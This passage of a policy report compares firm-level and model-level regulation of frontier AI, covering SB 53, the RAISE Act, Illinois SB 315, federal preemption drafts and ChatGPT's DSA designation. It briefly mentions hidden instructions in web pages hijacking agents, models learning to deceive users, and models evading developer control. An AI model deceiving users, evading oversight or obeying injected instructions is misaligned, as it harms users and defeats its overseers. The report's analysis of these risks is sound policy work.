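Another example is a developer that keeps its best model for internal use and trades with it on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model, but also on the developer's trading strategies, staff and other software, including smaller models that no threshold covers. If the developer also uses a model with hidden flaws to build the next model and watch for intruders, the flaws may spread to the systems that should detect them.

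Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that firms change more slowly than their products. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a legislator without technical training can more easily follow what those firms spend than how they train models.

They compare AI with drugs and banks. American law regulates drugs mostly product by product, because developing a drug takes years and its maker seldom does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial institutions as firms, because they provide services continuously and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI service is more like a bank. Its developer keeps changing it, and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. A service that was safe at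 release can therefore become unsafe even if its weights stay the same.

The comparison with banks works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. A developer cannot correct copies of weights it has already published, so an open-weight model is more like a pill. Drug regulators also supervise firms, by inspecting their factories, so the two approaches overlap more than the comparison suggests.

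Regulating the firm would avoid some of the boundary questions in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency found in anything they were training, storing or running. Developers might also have to report a major decision between regular reports if it was likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

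Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating uses partly because users are badly placed to act. Users can seldom detect that a model learned to deceive people during training, and they may be the people it deceives. Rules on use also affect far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. They point out that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This extreme result comes from the bill's broad wording, and a law can avoid it by listing specific uses, as the EU's high-risk rules do.

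### Choosing between spending, compute and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year developing broadly capable AI models, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Counting planned spending brings a new firm under the law before it has finished its first large model. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine the two tests.

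A spending test has its own accounting problems. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research, and its engineers work on both a general-purpose model and a video recommendation system. If the company attributes 30 per cent of that spending to general-purpose AI, the figure is $900 million and the company is exempt, but at 35 per cent it is $1.05 billion and the law applies. However, auditors have long experience dividing costs between projects, and the largest developers spend so much more than $1 billion that their status would not be in doubt.

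The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, was less favourable to tests of a developer's size. It considered generic developer thresholds a poor fit for AI at present, because a firm with few employees can build a very capable model, while a large company in a traditional industry may only be experimenting with AI. Training compute was its preferred measure of cost, but for most purposes it recommended combining compute with other measures.

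The working group and Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree less than they appear to. The working group's objection to counting employees is strong, but it applies only weakly to counting money spent on AI research, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose models is doing more than trying them out. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a combined trigger could be a sensible intermediate step. One of their examples would cover firms that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and also spend a certain amount each year. The states adopted a similar trigger but used revenue instead of spending.

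### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the Act adopts key elements of the working group's report.

The Act defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, counting its affiliates' revenue. The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer later adds.

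According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed earlier drafts by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

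The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
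- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers only some of the firm-level dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. It makes quietly abolishing a safeguard harder, because a large developer must follow its published safety framework and must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer must also assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. But the cybersecurity section required in the framework covers the weights of unreleased models, so a developer could satisfy it while protecting a secret training method badly. Theft of the weights is not by itself a reportable incident unless it results in death or bodily injury.

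The whistleblower rules come closest to treating the whole firm as the unit. They protect employees whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents. In AGORA's copy of the Act, their definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size. In the earlier example of a developer with one model above the threshold and nine below it, an employee who reported a catastrophic danger from one of the nine would be protected, even though the developer's published framework need not cover that model.

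### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a spending test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the act applied to anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A New York State Senate text also counted models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model.

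The legislature later replaced these provisions with definitions that closely follow California's. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and does not mention distillation. Because the test is now revenue rather than spending, a young firm that had spent $400 million on training and earned $20 million would have only the lighter duties, instead of all the duties it would have had under the first version.

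Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same two thresholds. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under all three laws, every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report serious incidents, and large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The laws differ mainly on deadlines, registration, audits and penalties.

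| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
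| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties.

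The disclosure statement works somewhat like a registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which must identify its major owners and give contact details. The developer also pays a share of the regulator's costs and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement. New York and Illinois must both publish lists of the large developers that have filed, so the public will see which firms accept that they are large developers. The EU has not yet published its equivalent list of models.

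New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

Illinois's audit comes closer than any other state's rules to supervising the firm itself. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor must check compliance and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could find that a firm had kept all its promises even if those promises were too weak.

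The penalties are small for firms of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the larger firm. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and the legal risk of breaking a published commitment than on the fines.

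Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. By copying the same definition, the states have mostly avoided the conflicting ways of counting compute that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. They could still interpret the definition differently, for example on whether to count failed training runs.

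### Three firms under SB 53

Three hypothetical firms differ in revenue and in whether they train models. The large developer trained a model using 3×10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year. The small developer trained a model using the same number of operations, but had $40 million in revenue and has no affiliates. The integrator had $30 billion in revenue and sells agents built on the large developer's model, but trains no models itself.

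| Under SB 53 | Large developer | Small developer | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
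| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No | No |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million | Yes | No | No |

The small developer's model may be as dangerous as the large developer's, but SB 53 does not require the small developer to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. Even the small developer's lighter duties are hard to enforce, because the civil penalties clause applies only to large frontier developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but if the firm failed to report an incident, the Attorney General would have to find some other law to use against it.

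A developer can also remain in the lighter class for months after it becomes large, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If its revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not have the full duties until January 2028.

The integrator has no duties under SB 53, however many customers it has. Fine-tuning the model would probably not change this, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. If one of the integrator's agents caused a serious incident, the integrator could report it voluntarily, as any member of the public can. The large developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but might never learn of it. The EU's code of practice has the same weakness.

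New York's law probably leads to the same result for the integrator, despite some loose drafting. Daily penalties apply to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a required disclosure statement. The Act never defines "large frontier model", but only large frontier developers are required to file.

In the running example, no firm would have duties under any of the three laws. Firm A trained its model with 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. Even if A had used four times as much compute and earned billions, its framework would not have to address the 300 retailers' rush to order stock, because the rush does not involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from control.

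### Splitting a firm to stay below the line

A developer with $800 million in revenue could try to avoid a firm-level threshold by splitting into two companies with $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's obligations. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

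The states' affiliate rule addresses the simple version of this objection by adding together the revenue of all companies that control each other or share a controller, directly or through intermediaries. The two $400 million companies would therefore each count as having $800 million. A small laboratory that belonged to a large technology company would likewise count its parent's revenue. The revenue of a large investor without control would not count, so a laboratory that depended on a wealthy partner for money and computing power could still count as small under the law.

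The affiliate rule does not apply to compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and a sister company adds 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, but neither company used more than 10^26 on its own. California might have trouble treating either as a frontier developer because SB 53 does not define "person". New York and Illinois could more easily do so because they define a person to include a group "acting in concert".

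### Firms and models outside the class

Common-control rules do not cover a capable developer that really has little revenue. Such firms exist because investors fund research long before there is anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

A spending test would cover more of these firms only if legislators set the threshold low enough. At the rental prices in the earlier SB 1047 example, a single run of 3×10^26 operations costs about $417 million. The small developer would have been above New York's original $100 million threshold but could remain below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. The states can defend revenue as easier to verify and as a measure of whether a firm can afford the duties, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the firm's model could do.

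Open weights are a harder problem. Suppose a large developer publishes its model's weights and goes bankrupt two years later. It would have had to review its risk assessment when deciding whether to publish, but after the bankruptcy nobody would have a duty under the state laws to monitor the model or report incidents. Thousands of organisations may still be running the model, but none of them trained it, so none is a frontier developer. A developer that survived but fell below $500 million in revenue would also lose the fuller duties of a large developer, while its published models stayed in use.

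Selling a model can have a similar effect. New York and Illinois require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state would know about the sale. But the buyer would not become a frontier developer, or take on a developer's duties, through the purchase if it has trained no frontier model of its own and is not under common control with the seller.

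Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to an answer when they say that, for the foreseeable future, frontier developers will build and control most of the systems used widely enough to be systemically risky. This is reasonable for hosted services such as chatbots, but it does not help with a model whose weights are already public.

The most serious objection is that dangerous capabilities can spread to developers behind the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that first took 2×10^26 operations would take about 2.2×10^25 two years later. That is well below the states' threshold, and many more firms could afford it. If the capability is help with a biological weapon, supervising only the largest firms would miss most of the danger.

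Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier had the dangerous capability, a second firm-level regime might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously curtail personal liberty and probably have little effect unless other countries did the same. They are most confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They also argue that even if the dangerous capability spread, firms at the frontier would still need their own rules, since the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks that weaker ones did not.

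That last argument is a convincing reason to regulate large developers, but not to regulate only them. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller firms' models might one day need another law. But under the Act's procedure for updating its definitions, the Department of Technology must keep "frontier model" focused on the frontier, so the compute threshold is likely to rise as models improve. A model with a dangerous capability would then move further outside the law each time the legislature raised the threshold, even though the model was no safer. New York's original clause on distilled models would have covered one common way for capabilities to spread, but the final Act omits it.

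### Federal proposals that could change the unit

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 by its terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In a March 2026 framework, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development, because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers.

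The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would draw a similar boundary for three years by blocking state laws on the development of models but not those on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this language could override all three state frontier laws. States could then regulate AI mainly through the firms that deploy and use it, the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan consider least suitable for the most advanced systems.

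The draft's federal rules for frontier models are its most important provisions for many developers and deployers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with developer size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would keep large developers as the main duty-holders and extend an audit requirement like Illinois's nationwide, under uniform standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

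Senate negotiators were considering a different combination in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would give AI firms a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The duty of care would apply to the firm, while the decision to block a release would apply to a particular model, much as American regulators decide on a particular drug.

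By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached a vote by the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills includes transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements for developers of advanced AI.

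## Deployed services and agents come under systemic rules, 2022 to 2026

The AI laws of the EU and the American states use mainly training compute to identify the largest developers or models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an older systemic law from 2022, uses a service's number of users instead. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA. AI agents are harder to bring under this kind of rule because the harm may come from several firms' agents reacting to each other, and no firm runs them all.

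### A service with 45 million users

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to online platforms (such as social networks and marketplaces) and online search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates these services as "very large", and the duties fall on the firm that provides the service.

Article 34 sets the scope. The provider must assess systemic risks that come from the design or functioning of the service and its "related systems", such as the algorithms that recommend content. The DSA never defines systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues explain that it lists four categories instead:

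- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. It must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

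Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. A platform keeps its DSA designation until it has spent a full year below 45 million users, even if a more advanced platform appears. The DSA also lacks the requirement in the AI Act's definition that a systemic risk affect the EU market.

The AI Act and the DSA treat hallucinations, or false answers from language models, differently. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for the newer GPT-4. If better models make fewer mistakes, it is hard to argue that the mistakes are specific to the most advanced models, as the AI Act requires. A provider could reply that a better model's errors do more harm because they are more convincing, but that depends on the case. Under the DSA, if a designated search engine gives voters the wrong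 election date, the provider has to treat that as a risk to elections, however old the model is.

Counting users also leaves gaps. Suppose ten firms each build an app with 20 million EU users on the same model. A fault in the model could reach up to 200 million people, but no app would meet the DSA's user threshold. Many of the apps would also be neither platforms nor search engines, so the DSA's systemic duties would not apply to them at any size.

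It can also be unclear which users to count. Zalando sells its own clothes alongside those of other sellers, and it argued that only some of its users used the marketplace. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld its designation. Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count all of its more than 83 million users.

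### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

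*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains how a chatbot came to count as a search engine. The DSA's definition covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would meet this definition once it could use the web. OpenAI has since built search into ChatGPT, and people can make it their browser's default search engine. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

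ChatGPT's status as a very large search engine does not depend on how much compute was used to train its model. If OpenAI switched ChatGPT to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to the model, but ChatGPT would keep its status.

The designation also covers parts of the business that a test of the model would miss. OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier that it would bring advertising in ChatGPT to more of Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of the advertisements. It must also consider risks to media pluralism, because the sources ChatGPT cites affect which publishers people read.

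Outside researchers vetted by a regulator also gain a right to request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and how well the company reduces them. Other researchers can get access to data already public on ChatGPT's interface. The AI Act's rules on models give researchers no comparable rights.

### Whether ordinary chat is covered

Most uses of ChatGPT may not involve a web search. The model can rewrite a letter, explain a bill or talk with people about their problems from its training alone, and someone who uses it only in these ways is not counted among the 159.1 million search users. That number is still far above the threshold, so the open question is the scope of OpenAI's duties, not whether the threshold is met.

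The Commission's announcement designates "ChatGPT" as a whole, and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, so by analogy the ChatGPT designation might cover only search. Even then, they see an argument that ordinary chat is a "related system" whose risks Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess.

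That case looks fairly strong. Snapchat's users write its messages, and its social network is a separate feature, whereas in ChatGPT the same assistant answers whether or not it searches the web first, and the user may not notice the difference. But if every function that shares a model with a search engine counts as a related system, a law about platforms and search engines starts to cover general-purpose AI, which the EU chose to regulate separately.

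Whether the duty covers all of ChatGPT or only its search feature matters most for risks to children and mental health. A teenager could confide in ChatGPT for hours every evening without ever triggering a search. If the duty covers only search, OpenAI would not have to assess how those conversations affect the teenager, even though mental well-being is one of the risks in the Commission's announcement.

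Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the Commission could still examine much of the underlying model even if it excluded chat. Training data and the ranking of outputs affect the quality of search answers, so they belong in an assessment of search. Examining them would help with false or biased information, but much less with emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### The UK's line between Google Search and Gemini

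The UK faced a similar boundary problem, but starting from a search engine that had added AI features. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. Under a 2024 Act, a large firm can be designated if it has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity. Google handles more than 90 per cent of general searches in the UK.

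The unit is therefore a firm in one line of business. The CMA included AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions. It left out the Gemini assistant, Google's closest equivalent to ChatGPT, but said it would keep this under review as people's habits changed.

| | EU: ChatGPT | UK: Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator designated | A service | A firm, for one activity |
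| Main test | 45 million monthly users | Market power and strategic significance |
| Purpose | Reducing risks to users and society | Fair competition |
| AI answers within search | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant | Unsettled | Not covered, but under review |

The British designation gives the CMA power to set rules on matters such as fair ranking and how Google uses publishers' content. It does not create a general duty to assess how AI answers affect elections or children. Someone could ask AI Mode and Gemini the same question and get much the same answer, but the designation would cover only the exchange with AI Mode. This distinction is tolerable in competition law, where the concern is Google's hold on the search market, but it would make little sense in a safety law, because bad medical advice is no less harmful from an assistant than from a search service.

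### How the EU joins its rules

Several EU rules can now apply to a single product. They treat ChatGPT in three ways:

| What the law classifies | What brings it under the rules | Risks OpenAI must assess | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Those specific to the most advanced capabilities | AI Office |
| ChatGPT as an AI system | An intended purpose on the high-risk list, from December 2027 | Those of the high-risk use | AI Office |
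| ChatGPT as a search engine | At least 45 million monthly users | The DSA's four categories | The Commission's DSA team |

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the provider already manages risks under the DSA, so the recital suggests presuming that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

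The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon fits poorly into the DSA's categories, so OpenAI should still have to assess it under Article 55 of the AI Act. But someone has to identify a less familiar risk before the presumption fails, and a provider that relies on the presumption has less reason to look for one. The passage is also a recital, so it guides interpretation but doesn't create a binding rule.

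Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if the provider assesses the model and the service together. The provider would have to ask how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks the combination creates. Microsoft, for example, could test the model behind Bing's chatbot thoroughly and still not learn how the chatbot changes what people find and read.

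#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It delayed the high-risk rules and also changed who supervises AI systems.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The original Act gave the AI Office powers over a system if its provider had also developed the underlying model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office's authority over these systems exclusive and extends it to cases where separate companies in the same corporate group developed the model and the system. It also gives the AI Office authority over any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine.

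For systems built on a provider's own model, there are exceptions. National authorities keep those related to products under existing EU safety laws, those for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities. In the running example, the new rule divides supervision of the purchasing agent according to who owns what:

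| Arrangement | Who supervises the agent's provider |
|---|---|
| Firm A sells its own purchasing agent | AI Office |
| A subsidiary of Firm A sells the agent | AI Office |
| Independent Firm C builds the agent on B's version of A's model | National authority |
| Firm C's agent is part of a very large online marketplace | AI Office |

In all four cases, an unrelated retailer that uses the agent stays under national supervision. The same software can therefore change supervisor when one firm buys another, even though its risks have not changed.

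The change makes sense for a firm that controls both model and product, because a fault in ChatGPT might come from the weights, the system prompt or the search tool, and one supervisor can now examine all three. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect premises and copy records. It can also impose periodic penalties on a firm of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

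But the Omnibus changes who supervises without creating a duty to assess a new kind of risk. Ordering stock is still not a high-risk use, so whoever supervises Firm C's agent has few rules to enforce. Supervision of agents built by independent firms also remains divided between national authorities and the AI Office, and knowledge of the model and the product is already most divided in these cases.

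In one recital, the European Parliament and Council also kept the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI within large platforms, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Under the same recital, regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the firm agrees.

Suppose an audit under the DSA finds that ChatGPT's answers on voting are unreliable because of how OpenAI trained the model. The AI Office could not use that audit against OpenAI without the firm's consent, and would have to request the evidence again under its own powers. This protects the firm's right to know what it is answering for, but hinders the joint assessment that Hacker and colleagues recommend.

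### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues divide systemic risk in AI into four levels, according to how a local failure becomes a wide one.

When many organisations depend on a single leading language model, any bias in it appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Several models can also fail together, perhaps because their developers used similar training data or because agents react to one another. For example, trading systems may all sell in the same crisis.

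The other two levels concern where a model is used. On a **platform**, recommendations can spread the model's output to millions of people, as happened with sexualised images from Grok on X. When a model is part of an **institution**, its errors can become official decisions. For example, a predictive policing system trained on biased records may send more officers to the same districts. The officers then record more offences there, which appears to confirm the prediction.

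They judge whether a failure at any of these levels is systemic by its scale, whether it harms society beyond the sum of the individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it, and how far it can spread through connections that are hard to predict. For example, one false answer about a person's birthday is not systemic, but falsehoods widespread enough to make people stop trusting evidence in court would be.

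The levels do not themselves determine who should have the duties, but they make the gaps easier to find:

| Level | Obvious duty-holder | Main EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The model's provider | AI Act, if the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Several models | None | Parts of the code of practice, for one provider's model at a time |
| Model and platform | The platform's provider | DSA, if the platform has 45 million users |
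| Model and institution | The institution and its supplier | High-risk rules, for listed uses |

The purchasing agents belong to both of the first two levels. Firm A or Firm C could address the mistake that all 300 retailers' agents share, but neither controls how the sales agents react to it.

### Who can see and control an agent

Reed and colleagues point out that regulation usually assumes a business can foresee the risks of its own activities. A business that uses an agent may know only the goal. For example, a retailer may want cheap stock and leave its agent to decide whom to contact, which information to rely on and when to buy.

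Anthropic's experiments with a vending business suggest that developers have trouble foreseeing this too. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop in 2025, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic improved the model and the controls and added a second agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The journalists behaved differently from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic controlled both the model and the software around it, so a firm that supplies only the model would know even less about how the deployed system would behave.

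Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the organisation that uses an agent. A supplier may know about a fault and keep it confidential. It may have created a fault without noticing. Or the fault may exist only in the interaction between several suppliers' technologies, so none of them has anything to disclose. More disclosure would help with the first problem and better testing with the second, but the third requires someone to test the technologies together.

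Some of the relevant firms have no role under the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the companies behind an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. Firm C's agent depends on a supplier database and a payment service. If the database showed old stock figures, the agent could place the wrong orders even with a perfect model. The Act would rely mainly on contracts to make the database company cooperate, and its provisions on such contracts concern high-risk systems.

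Incident reporting has a related weakness. A provider must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its model or system. If an agent, two tools and another firm's agent all contributed to an incident, each provider may have too little evidence to establish that link, so none would have to report it.

Recent changes in EU law help with part of this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. An assistant that Firm C sells for "running a shop" could then be high-risk because it can also rank job applicants. The Omnibus also requires a system's original provider to share known failure modes and give access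 for testing when another firm turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm, with the regulated user remaining primarily responsible. This is sensible for a bank, which already has a regulator and a compliance department, but a shop that orders stock through an agent has neither, so there is no primary duty for the other actors to share.

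### Which actors existing rules bind

Most countries have so far placed legal duties near the user's end of the AI supply chain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual legal provisions in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, looking for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

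Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The existing duties fall on deployers, purchasers of AI, online platforms, and firms that were already supervised for other reasons. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it. Several have set up bodies to test models, but almost none can act on the results.

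The prohibitions follow the same pattern. They concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually cannot begin until someone has misused the system.

Schwab and colleagues excluded the United States and China by surveying only jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Governments there unsurprisingly regulate the firms they can reach. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major prohibition. Even so, the result raises a concern about the purchasing-agent case. In most of these places, any binding duty would probably fall on the retailers or Firm C, and none on A and B, which determined how the model responds to a shortage warning. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that a developer may do less about safety when the law puts the whole burden on the next firm.

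### Registering agents

If an agent can spend several days negotiating and signing contracts, the people it deals with may not know whom to sue when something goes wrong. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a public register modeled on company law. Someone with a claim against a company does not have to track down its shareholders, because the company has filed an official name and an address for legal documents.

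Each AI agent would likewise have a durable public identity linking it to an accountable person or firm. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. If the agent broke the law or failed to meet safety standards, the government could revoke the registration, and lawful businesses would stop trading with it. Hadfield describes this as a kind of off-switch. Because the agent's trading partners would enforce it, it could also work against an agent whose owner was abroad.

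Who holds the duty would depend on a separate choice about liability. Hadfield discusses making either the user who sends out the agent or the developer that supplies the underlying model strictly liable for the agent's actions. Neither option fits the running example well, because the retailer, as user, cannot inspect the model, and Firm A, as developer, does not know what Firms B and C did to it. Firm C, the integrator, is a better candidate because it chose the prompts, the tools and the spending powers.

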